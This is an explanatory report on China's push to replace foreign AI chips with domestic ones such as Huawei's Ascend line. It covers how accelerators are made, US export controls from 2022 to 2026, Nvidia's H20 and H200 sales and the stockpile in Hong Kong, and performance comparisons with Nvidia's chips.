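# China's drive to replace foreign AI chips: production, performance, state policy and supercomputers

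## AI accelerators, how they are made, and four meanings of "replace"

Chinese companies and the Chinese state are trying to replace foreign AI chips, the processors that train and run artificial intelligence models, with chips made in China. Until recently most of these processors came from Nvidia, an American company. Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment, leads the effort with a family of chips called Ascend. Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and some smaller firms have their own designs.

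China's ambition to replace foreign chips predates the present trade conflict. In 2014 the Chinese government set the goal of a world-leading semiconductor industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. Chinese buyers still preferred foreign chips, which were generally better. But the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them since October 2022, and of the fast memory used in those chips since December 2024, so buyers who liked Nvidia's products had to plan for losing them.

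### What an accelerator does

An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the input by those weights and adds up the results, many billions of times. Training runs the same kind of arithmetic on huge quantities of text or images and adjusts the weights a little after each pass. A general-purpose processor can do this arithmetic, but slowly, because it is designed to run varied instructions one after another. An accelerator is a processor specialised for this arithmetic, with much of its silicon devoted to units that multiply and add at the same time. Nvidia's accelerators grew out of graphics processors, which is why people still call them GPUs.

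Engineers measure an accelerator's speed in operations per second. This figure means little without the precision, the number of bits that represent each number, because a chip performs more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, performs about two quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

An AI chip's speed depends on how fast it can fetch numbers from memory as well as how fast it can do arithmetic on them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, distinguishes two stages in running a model. During "prefill" the model processes the user's prompt, and arithmetic speed is usually the limit. During "decode" it produces the answer, repeatedly reading its weights and stored intermediate results from memory, and memory speed is often the limit. A chip can therefore do fairly well at one stage and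 badly at the other. Huawei split its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, into two versions, one for each stage.

### From design to server

The first step in making an accelerator is designing it. Nvidia is the leading foreign designer and Huawei the leading Chinese one. Their engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software from companies such as the American firm Cadence. Programs use the finished chip through software that the designers also write, CUDA for Nvidia and CANN for Huawei.

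Nvidia has no chip factories. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei's main foundry is SMIC, the largest in China. The foundry prints circuits onto a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across, and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The die that does the calculating is the logic die. Foundries label each generation of manufacturing in nanometres, and a lower label means denser transistors and so more computing power from the same area. The most advanced printing machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). ASML of the Netherlands makes them, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them to Chinese customers. SMIC has to use older machines that work with deep ultraviolet light (DUV) and print the finest layers in several exposures, which is slower and leaves more room for error.

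The logic die needs memory close by. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of ordinary memory dies, linked to the logic die by thousands of tiny wires. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all of it. CXMT, the leading Chinese maker, began producing HBM in quantity only recently. Memory has also become the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) put memory at about two-thirds of component costs by the end of 2025, averaged over the chips of the four leading American designers.

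Packaging joins these parts into one unit. The packager sets the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that carries dense wiring. This also lets designers get round the size limit on a single die, roughly 850 square millimetres. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for example, puts two large logic dies and eight memory stacks in one package. TSMC dominates this step as well. The Chinese firms JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience in more ordinary packaging, and Epoch AI counts the field among China's relative strengths.

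The last step is building the server. Supermicro, an American firm, builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and Inspur is China's national champion in servers. For demanding work, servers must act together. Nvidia uses its fastest links to join 72 accelerators in a single rack, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 across 16 racks. Such a group is called a scale-up domain. Chinese operators use the term "supernode". Global Times' *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* (2026), quoting the state-owned carrier China Telecom, describes a supernode as chips from many servers combined into one large computing unit.

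So China has a firm at every step. But each step also needs machines, which come largely from abroad. Besides ASML, the big foreign suppliers include Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Naura is one of the main Chinese suppliers.

### The US controls, 2022 to 2024

Governments care about this supply chain because computing power largely determines what an AI developer can do. Epoch AI notes that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of accelerators. A developer with fewer must train smaller models, wait longer or serve fewer users. The military argument comes mainly from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that writes the export rules. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) lists faster military planning and logistics, electronic warfare, radar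 and signals intelligence as uses for advanced AI, and describes facial-recognition surveillance as a danger to human rights. Elsewhere BIS adds calculations for weapons design, including for nuclear weapons. BIS was justifying its own rules, and it does not estimate how much computing power any of these uses takes. Its case that accelerators have military value is fairly strong, but it is much harder to tell from it how much a given shortage would hurt a given military programme.

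Some restrictions predate the AI boom. BIS put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, in 2019. In 2020 it went further and required a licence from any company in the world that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. TSMC's factories use such equipment, so Huawei could no longer lawfully order its advanced chips there. Three later packages extended the restrictions from one company to China as a whole:

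- 7 October 2022: chips, supercomputers and tools. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) required licences for advanced AI chips, for computers containing them and for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. It also covered equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced logic chips (16 or 14 nanometres and below) or advanced memory, and it limited the help that Americans could give those factories. Nvidia's A100 and H100 fell under the rule, and Nvidia brought out the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips.
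- 17 October 2023: more chips and more tools. BIS stopped using link speed as a test. Instead it restricted any chip above either of two thresholds, one for total performance and a new one for performance density, meaning performance relative to the area of silicon. That caught the A800 and H800. BIS also extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate, so that a foreign subsidiary could not buy what its parent could not. Nvidia answered with weaker chips, chiefly the H20.
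- 2 December 2024: memory, with further tools. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) restricted HBM for the first time, added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and 3 types of software, and placed 140 more organisations on the Entity List. Foreign-made equipment could now come under American rules if it contained even one American chip.

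The 2022 and 2023 rules on finished chips limited what China could buy, while the tool rules and the 2024 memory rule limited what it could make. BIS said in 2024 that one of its two aims was to impair an indigenous Chinese semiconductor ecosystem. The rules also had gaps. Companies had until 31 December 2024 to comply with the HBM restrictions, and Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month. CXMT, the firm China's own HBM depends on most, stayed off the Entity List and could still buy some American equipment. Washington has since loosened some controls and tightened others.

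### Four things "replace" can mean

People who say "replace" most often mean market share, the fraction of the accelerators bought in China that Chinese companies supply. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a projection by the market-research firm TrendForce that this share would reach 50% in 2026. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect it to go much higher. Such figures depend on whether one counts chips, money or computing power, and the three shares can differ widely when domestic chips are weaker and cheaper. The share also rises when imports fall, even if domestic factories produce nothing extra.

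Total computing power is the amount of calculation Chinese developers can do, whoever made the chips. Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides each chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. On these estimates, Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but supply less than 4% as much computing power (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million).

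This comparison covers only two companies' output, while China's total also includes chips from other Chinese designers, licensed and smuggled imports, and foreign data centres that Chinese firms rent. The conversion also uses paper specifications, which leave out memory, the links between chips and software quality. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real disadvantage today is probably larger than its disadvantage on paper because of its software.

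Parity means that a Chinese product performs as well as the best foreign one. A Chinese system can reach parity even if its individual chips do not. The better version of the Ascend 950 does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, a chip four years older. But Huawei links more chips together, so one of its systems may compete with an Nvidia rack, though it uses more hardware and electricity. A company could also reach parity with Nvidia's best chip while making only a thousand of its own.

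Independence, finally, is the ability to keep producing chips when foreign suppliers stop selling logic dies, memory, or the tools that make both. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, shows that independence can lag far behind the other three. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in the chip. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) count more than 2.9 million dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC in breach of US controls. They argue that without this stock Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower.

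### Import substitution and self-sufficiency

The Ascend 910C also shows the difference between import substitution and self-sufficiency, which newspapers often treat as the same thing. Import substitution is a policy of replacing imported goods with domestic ones. When a Chinese cloud company buys a 910C instead of an Nvidia chip, that is import substitution, and the trade figures for accelerators will reflect it. Self-sufficiency also requires that the country could keep making the chip without any foreign supplier, and a 910C with Taiwanese logic and Korean memory does very little to achieve that.

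Chinese officials have long called the stricter goal "independent and controllable", as BIS translates the phrase in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS takes it to mean an industry that is fully under government control and does not rely on foreign suppliers. Chinese state media draw the distinction too. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) lists import substitution and autonomy across the industrial chain as separate areas of progress.

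Replacing imported chips with domestic ones can even increase a country's dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment, at least for a time, because the new factories need machines. CSIS reports that many American toolmakers' sales to China still grew because the Chinese industry was expanding so quickly, though they would have grown more if Chinese chipmakers had not been designing out American equipment. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, but the gain probably came mostly from equipment for older kinds of chip.

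### An invented example

Suppose a country buys 100 accelerators in a year, 90 foreign and 10 domestic. A foreign chip supplies one unit of computing power and a domestic chip half a unit. The government then stops all imports, and domestic factories triple their output the following year.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought | 90 | 0 |
| Domestic chips bought | 10 | 30 |
| Domestic share of chips | 10% | 100% |
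| Computing power bought | 95 units | 15 units |
| Power of a domestic chip relative to a foreign one | half | half |

Replacement is complete by market share, and domestic output has tripled, but the country's new supply of computing power has fallen by 84%. A laboratory that wants to train a large model is far worse off. To get back to 95 units of computing power, the factories would have to make 190 chips of the current quality. If they could make only 30, each would have to be more than three times as powerful as the foreign chip it replaced.

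The table is not enough to judge independence, because the example does not specify where the memory in the 30 chips came from. If it came from abroad, another foreign export ban could reduce the 15 units to zero.

The figures also cover only one year's purchases. The country still owns the accelerators it bought earlier, and if those amount to 500 units, its total rises to 515 instead of 595. A ban on imports slows growth at first and does most of its damage over several years, as old chips wear out and rivals elsewhere keep buying. China's actual position is less severe than the example, since its developers still get some foreign computing power.

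### How fast is "rapidly"?

Replacing foreign chips "rapidly" here means doing so by the end of 2028 or, on a looser reading, by the end of 2030. The earlier date is the last year for which Epoch AI models Huawei's output in detail, and Huawei's published plans include two more generations of Ascend chips after the 950 by then. The later date is the deadline that the Chinese government set in 2014. Huawei also plans its first Ascend chip with stacked logic dies for 2030, which is its main hope of getting around the limits of SMIC's manufacturing.

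In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the launch of the next chip in the series, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027 (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*). Epoch AI's forecast uses the older timetable, so it may understate Huawei's performance in 2027. The change probably matters less for the number of chips, because Epoch AI considers memory the tightest limit on Huawei's near-term output, and an earlier launch does not by itself increase the supply of memory.

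## Nvidia's retreat from the Chinese market

Nvidia's sales of AI accelerators to China nearly stopped twice between April 2025 and November 2026. The first time, Washington blocked the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 US export rules. The second time, Washington had agreed to allow exports of the much better H200, but Beijing kept most of them out.

### The H20 in 2025

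The H20 did only about 15% as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, but its faster memory made it quite good at decode. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for stock and supply contracts that it could no longer use. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump said that Washington would take 15% of the revenue in return.

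The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that there were any, but officials still discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025 came to only about $50 million. In October, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

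### Licences and a tariff for the H200

In December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump cleared the sale of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is essentially an H100 with larger and faster memory and the same arithmetic speed. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the decision into a rule on 15 January. BIS had previously reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial. It would now judge each application on its merits if the chip fell below two limits. The first limit was 21,000 for "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000. The second limit was a memory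 speed of 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the H200 reaches about 4,800.

For each product, the exporter also had to limit the computing power it sent to China to half of what it had shipped to American customers. It had to certify that the exports would not delay any American order or take foundry capacity from American buyers. The Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment.

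The easier review covered only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a chip sent directly from there to China still faced the presumption of denial. So Nvidia had to bring the chips to the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff, before sending them to China. The tariff was separate from the BIS rule. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) says the purpose of the detour was to collect the tariff.

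Washington approved about ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that "very few" H200s had shipped and called the quantity "trivial", as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

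### Beijing's import approvals

Chips with an American licence also needed Beijing's approval to enter mainland China. In July the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. They wanted companies to prioritise Chinese processors for inference, the running of finished models.

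The first deliveries came in August, to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, which in practice meant Hong Kong. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip can arrive there under an American licence and still need Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that Hong Kong cannot supply enough electricity to run them all. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need about 420 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking.

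About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, roughly a tenth of what their American licences allowed. Small numbers of chips had also come in through intermediaries.

### Nvidia's halt and the November rules

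On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its data-centre revenue, which had risen 110% from a year earlier to $107.6 billion. In late 2023 Kress, as finance chief, had put the share from China and other restricted countries at 20% to 25%.

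There are at least two plausible reasons for the halt, either of which would have been enough. Commercially, Nvidia had little to gain from sending more chips while Beijing was leaving so many in Hong Kong. Politically, Huang, who had lobbied hard for the Chinese business, had resigned the week before amid a scandal. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security policy and export controls, Technopolis News reports. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

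The rule that BIS issued that week was probably not the direct cause, since it mainly concerns a different route to Nvidia's chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the best accelerators could still rent time on them in other countries. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release, gives the closing of that route as the rule's purpose. Oddly, it also credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the term that American agencies must now use for artificial intelligence, under an order from the president.)

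The official text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes four changes, and none of them withdraws the H200 licences:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. BIS will review applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, are exempt.
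- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.
- Foundries and packagers have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a designer in a restricted country is harmless.
- BIS formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that it never enforced.

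The threshold for a "significant volume" is 12 million points of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 of them. Training a leading model takes far more, so the rule also covers much smaller rentals. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites, because BIS adds together the performance of data centres that work as one system. Operators already above it when the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of these older arrangements contestable, so there may be lawsuits.

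This rule could affect China's total computing power more than Nvidia's halt, because Beijing was already keeping out most of the H200s, while the rented chips were in use. How much Chinese companies lose will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

### Who counts the Chinese market

When Huang said "zero" in October 2025, he was describing new sales of Nvidia's data-centre accelerators at that time, and the figure does not match those for the whole year. Two research firms give a better picture, though they count differently.

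| Source | Year | Chinese share | Foreign share | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 2024 | about 30% | about 70% | accelerators shipped |
| TrendForce, in Deng | 2025 | 66% | 34% | AI server market, unit not given |
| TrendForce, in Deng | 2026 (forecast) | 79% | 21% | AI server market, unit not given |

IDC counted about 2.7 million accelerators shipped in China in 2024, and Chinese brands supplied roughly 820,000 of them. The TrendForce figures date from June and come from *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). Some of the difference between the 30% and 66% in the table may come from the change of method, so the table does not establish a jump of that size in a single year. The fall in the foreign share from 34% to 21% is more reliable because one firm produced both numbers.

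TrendForce's Chinese share has two parts. In its 2026 forecast, chip companies such as Huawei and Cambricon have 56% of the market, up from 46%, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves have 23%, up from 20%. CSIS cites an earlier TrendForce projection of only 50% for 2026, which may have left out the internet companies' own chips. If it included them, TrendForce has since raised its forecast a great deal. TrendForce classifies chips by who designed them, so the Ascend 910C counts as Chinese despite its foreign dies and memory.

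Huawei says it has passed Nvidia in China. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for 2026. TrendForce forecasts a 21% share for all foreign suppliers together and 56% for Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chip companies. Huawei, the largest of that group, would need at most about three-eighths of the group's share to pass Nvidia. The claim is harder to support for 2025, when foreign suppliers had 34% and the group had 46%. If Nvidia had nearly all of the foreign share, Huawei would have needed almost three-quarters of the group's share.

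None of these figures measures computing power, on which the Chinese share would probably be lower. The foreign share of units could also recover. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that American rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Three million cards is twice Huawei's estimated output of accelerators for 2026. Beijing could stop these orders as it stopped the H200s. But if the cards arrive and the research firms count them as AI chips, the foreign share will rise sharply again.

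### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about as much computing power as 600,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, will make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, so the Hong Kong stock equals about two-thirds of Huawei's projected output for the year.

Suppose that Huawei sold its whole 2026 output in China and that the H200s were its only competition:

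| | H200s admitted | H200s kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's share of chips | 71% | 100% |
| Huawei's share of computing power | 59% | 100% |
| Total new computing power (H100-equivalents) | 1,480,000 | 880,000 |

In this simplified market, keeping the H200s out raises the domestic share by 29 or 41 percentage points, depending on the measure, and cuts new computing power by 41%.

The 600,000 figure is uncertain because it comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, that many H200s would cost $12 billion, five times the $2.4 billion Nvidia reported for the quarter. Earlier quarters cannot explain the gap if Kessler was right that shipments up to mid-July were trivial. Nvidia or a distributor may still have owned most of the stock and not yet recorded a sale, or the figure may be too high. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 120,000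 H200s, equal to about 14% of Huawei's output, so Beijing would still have been giving up computing power, but much less of it.

Beijing's stated goal of self-reliance explains the choice fairly well. AsiaOne attributes the import limits to concern about dependence on American technology. Recent events support that concern. Washington cut off the H20 with little warning in 2025, and Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 eleven days after Reuters reported the stockpile. A company that had planned its data centres around a steady supply of H200s would now be in trouble.

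But there is a good argument that China could have bought H200s while they were on offer and kept building its own chips, because H200s already installed keep working after the exporter stops selling. The remaining dependence would be mostly on software. Engineers who train models on Nvidia's chips write for CUDA, which leaves fewer teams finding and fixing faults in Huawei's CANN. Buying and running Nvidia's hardware also uses money and electricity that could go to domestic hardware. Whether these effects are large enough to slow Chinese chipmakers is disputed.

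Beijing did not ban the H200 outright, which suggests it saw the harm in doing so. It let in some chips for training, where the H200 and Nvidia's software are hardest to replace, and steered inference towards Chinese processors. That is a sensible way to ration a scarce import, though Beijing let in very few chips.

Chinese technology companies wanted many more Nvidia chips. By the end of October a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which the companies could not legally import at all, cost more than 20 million yuan. The RTX orders suggest that buyers would take even weaker Nvidia chips in bulk. Alibaba wanted Nvidia's chips even though it designs its own.

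China has come close to replacing foreign AI chips in only one of the four senses, market share. If TrendForce's forecast holds, Chinese designers will supply almost four-fifths of the market in 2026, but part of that gain comes from imports that Beijing turned away. China has less total computing power than it would have had with those imports, and the November rule may reduce it further. Chinese chips are still some way from parity with Nvidia's. AsiaOne reports that they have yet to match some abilities of the H200, which is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. China has made some progress on independence, but only in finished chips, for which its companies now rely less on Nvidia.

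## How far Chinese accelerators trail Nvidia's

Huawei's best accelerator of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, but it reads its memory slightly faster. So the size of the gap depends on what the buyer wants to do with the chip.

### What decides a chip's worth

Companies advertise arithmetic speed more than any other figure, and that speed depends on how many bits store each number. The Ascend 950 runs about twice as fast in FP8, an 8-bit format, as in 16-bit arithmetic, and about four times as fast in FP4, a 4-bit format. The shorter formats are less precise, since 4 bits can represent only 16 different values. Developers usually train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and then convert the finished weights to 8 or 4 bits so that the model needs less computing power to run. FP4 speed therefore matters mainly for running models.

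Memory size determines how much of a model fits on one chip, and memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can read that memory. Link speed is how fast chips exchange data. Buyers also look at price and at power use, because a data centre has a limited electricity supply.

In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech he gave as one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, Xu (2025) described two uses for each version of the Ascend 950. The 950PR is for prefill (reading the prompt) and recommendation systems, both of which depend mostly on arithmetic. The 950DT is for decode (writing the answer) and training. Training needs fast links as well as fast memory. Many chips each hold part of the model and must exchange results after every step, so slow links leave them idle.

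An invented example shows how much the stage matters. Take a model with 100 billion 8-bit weights, which fill 100 gigabytes, and a prompt of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). For each token of the prompt, the chip does about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2 quadrillion operations in all. For each token of the answer, it has to read all 100 gigabytes again. If a single user has the whole chip and the chip reaches its peak speed, the results are:

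| Chip | Time to read the prompt | Speed of writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 2 seconds | 16 tokens per second |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 seconds | 40 tokens per second |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 second | 48 tokens per second |

The 950DT is half as fast as the H200 at the first task and more than 80% as fast at the second. Operators serve many users at once, so each reading of the weights produces a token for every user. This makes arithmetic speed matter more in decode than the example suggests.

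### The chips side by side

The table below gives computing speeds in quadrillions of operations per second. The figures for Huawei's future chips come from its annual conference in September 2026, as reported by the Russian trade site ServerNews in *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Link speeds count one direction only, although Huawei and Nvidia usually advertise the sum of both directions.

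| Chip | Available | FP8 speed | FP4 speed | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | none | none | 128 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 (plan) | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 | 1.1 |
| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 (plan) | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
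| Ascend 970 | 2028 (plan) | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 | 2.2 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 (plan) | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2 | none | 80 | 3.4 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 2 | none | 141 | 4.8 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | – | 13.5 | 288 | 8 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | – | about 35 | 288 | 22 | 1.8 |

"None" means the chip has no circuits for that format. The B300 is the later version of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and Rubin is the next generation. Their FP8 cells are blank because analysts mostly compare these two chips at FP4.

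The 910C beats its successor at 16-bit arithmetic. Xu gave 300 quadrillion operations per second for a system of 384 such chips, or about 0.78 quadrillion per chip, while the 950DT reaches 0.55. Huawei made the new chip with much less silicon, using two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres instead of two of about 665. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason was that smaller dies contain fewer defects. The 950's gains come from shorter number formats, faster links and, in the 950DT, faster memory. Epoch AI converts the 910C to H100-equivalents by its 16-bit speed and the 950 by its 8-bit speed, so the older chip counts for more in its totals, at about 0.8 of an H100 compared with about 0.5 for the newer one.

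### Announced and delivered specifications

Huawei launched the 950PR on schedule, but the versions it sells are slower than the one it announced. Lockwood's *ascend 910*, research notes based largely on Huawei's documents, lists two versions. The faster one performs 0.92 quadrillion FP8 operations per second and the slower one 0.80 quadrillion, while Xu had promised 1 quadrillion. The slower version also has 112 gigabytes of memory instead of 128. Huawei uses it in the Atlas 350, a plug-in card that went on sale on 20 March 2026.

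Chipmakers, including Nvidia, commonly sell chips with some cores switched off so that they can use dies with small faults. The best version of the 950DT reaches its announced speed, but Huawei also lists two weaker ones. Buyers should probably expect future Ascend chips, at least the cheaper versions, to fall 10% or 20% short of their announced figures.

On a rough comparison, Nvidia's older H200 is up to about twice as power-efficient as the Atlas 350. The Atlas draws less than 600 watts, so it performs at least 1.3 trillion FP8 operations per second per watt, while an H200 at its 700-watt limit performs about 2.8 trillion. Nvidia's newer chips are further ahead. The company says Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell.

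Chinese officials and journalists have often compared domestic chips with Nvidia's H20. The Atlas 350 does about 2.7 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H20, but its memory is less than half as fast. It is better at processing long prompts and probably worse at generating answers.

### The gap with Blackwell and Rubin

At FP4, Nvidia's B300 does 13.5 quadrillion operations per second and Huawei's Ascend 950 does 2, a gap of 6.75 times. Part of the gap comes from silicon area, since the B300 has two logic dies, each close to the maximum manufacturable size, and about twice the total area of the 950. Epoch AI attributes the rest to denser transistors, core design, clock speed and power. The memory gap is much smaller, with the B300 having twice the capacity and bandwidth of the 950DT.

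For prefill, the fairer comparison may be with Nvidia's cheaper RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell graphics card with ordinary graphics memory. On paper, Huawei's 950PR has about the same FP4 speed and memory bandwidth, according to Epoch AI. Neither product suits work that depends on fast memory.

Epoch AI expects the gap on paper to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. This matches a comparison of Rubin, at about 35 quadrillion FP4 operations per second, with the 950, which Epoch AI assumed would remain Huawei's best chip for most of that year. That assumption follows Huawei's old timetable, and Huawei has since moved the 960DT up to the first quarter. Wang Tao, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in a September 2026 speech that development had gone better than expected. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026), a Chinese technology report on the speech, also puts the 960PR in the third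 quarter.

On the new schedule, Rubin leads by about 9 times once the 960DT arrives, and by a little over 4 times once the 960PR follows. The second figure understates the gap, because the 960PR has only a quarter of the 960DT's memory bandwidth and is meant mainly for prefill and recommendations. Still, Shilov (2026) noted in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR's 8 quadrillion FP4 operations per second are twice what observers had expected.

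Huawei's new plan raises the Ascend 970's FP4 target from the 8 quadrillion operations per second planned in 2025 to 14 quadrillion, but lowers its FP8 target from 4 quadrillion to 3.6 quadrillion. That is a sensible trade for a company whose customers mostly want to run finished models, since circuits for 4-bit numbers are small. It does less for training, where most of the work still uses longer numbers.

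There are two reasons to be careful with these dates. First, sales start after a chip is "ready", and Huawei plans to sell the first air-cooled servers with the 960 in the second quarter of 2027 and the first liquid-cooled ones in the third. Second, the 960 will use the same manufacturing process as the 950, according to Epoch AI. Huawei therefore has to double the speed mostly by using larger dies or putting more of them in each package, and both are harder to make.

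### Performance for the money

Per dollar, Huawei looks much better. It does not publish an authoritative price for the 950DT, but Epoch AI assumes about $20,000, against roughly $40,000 for a B300:

| | B300 | 950DT | B300's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | $40,000 | $20,000 | |
| FP4 arithmetic per dollar (trillion operations per second) | 0.34 | 0.10 | 3.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar (GB/s) | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |

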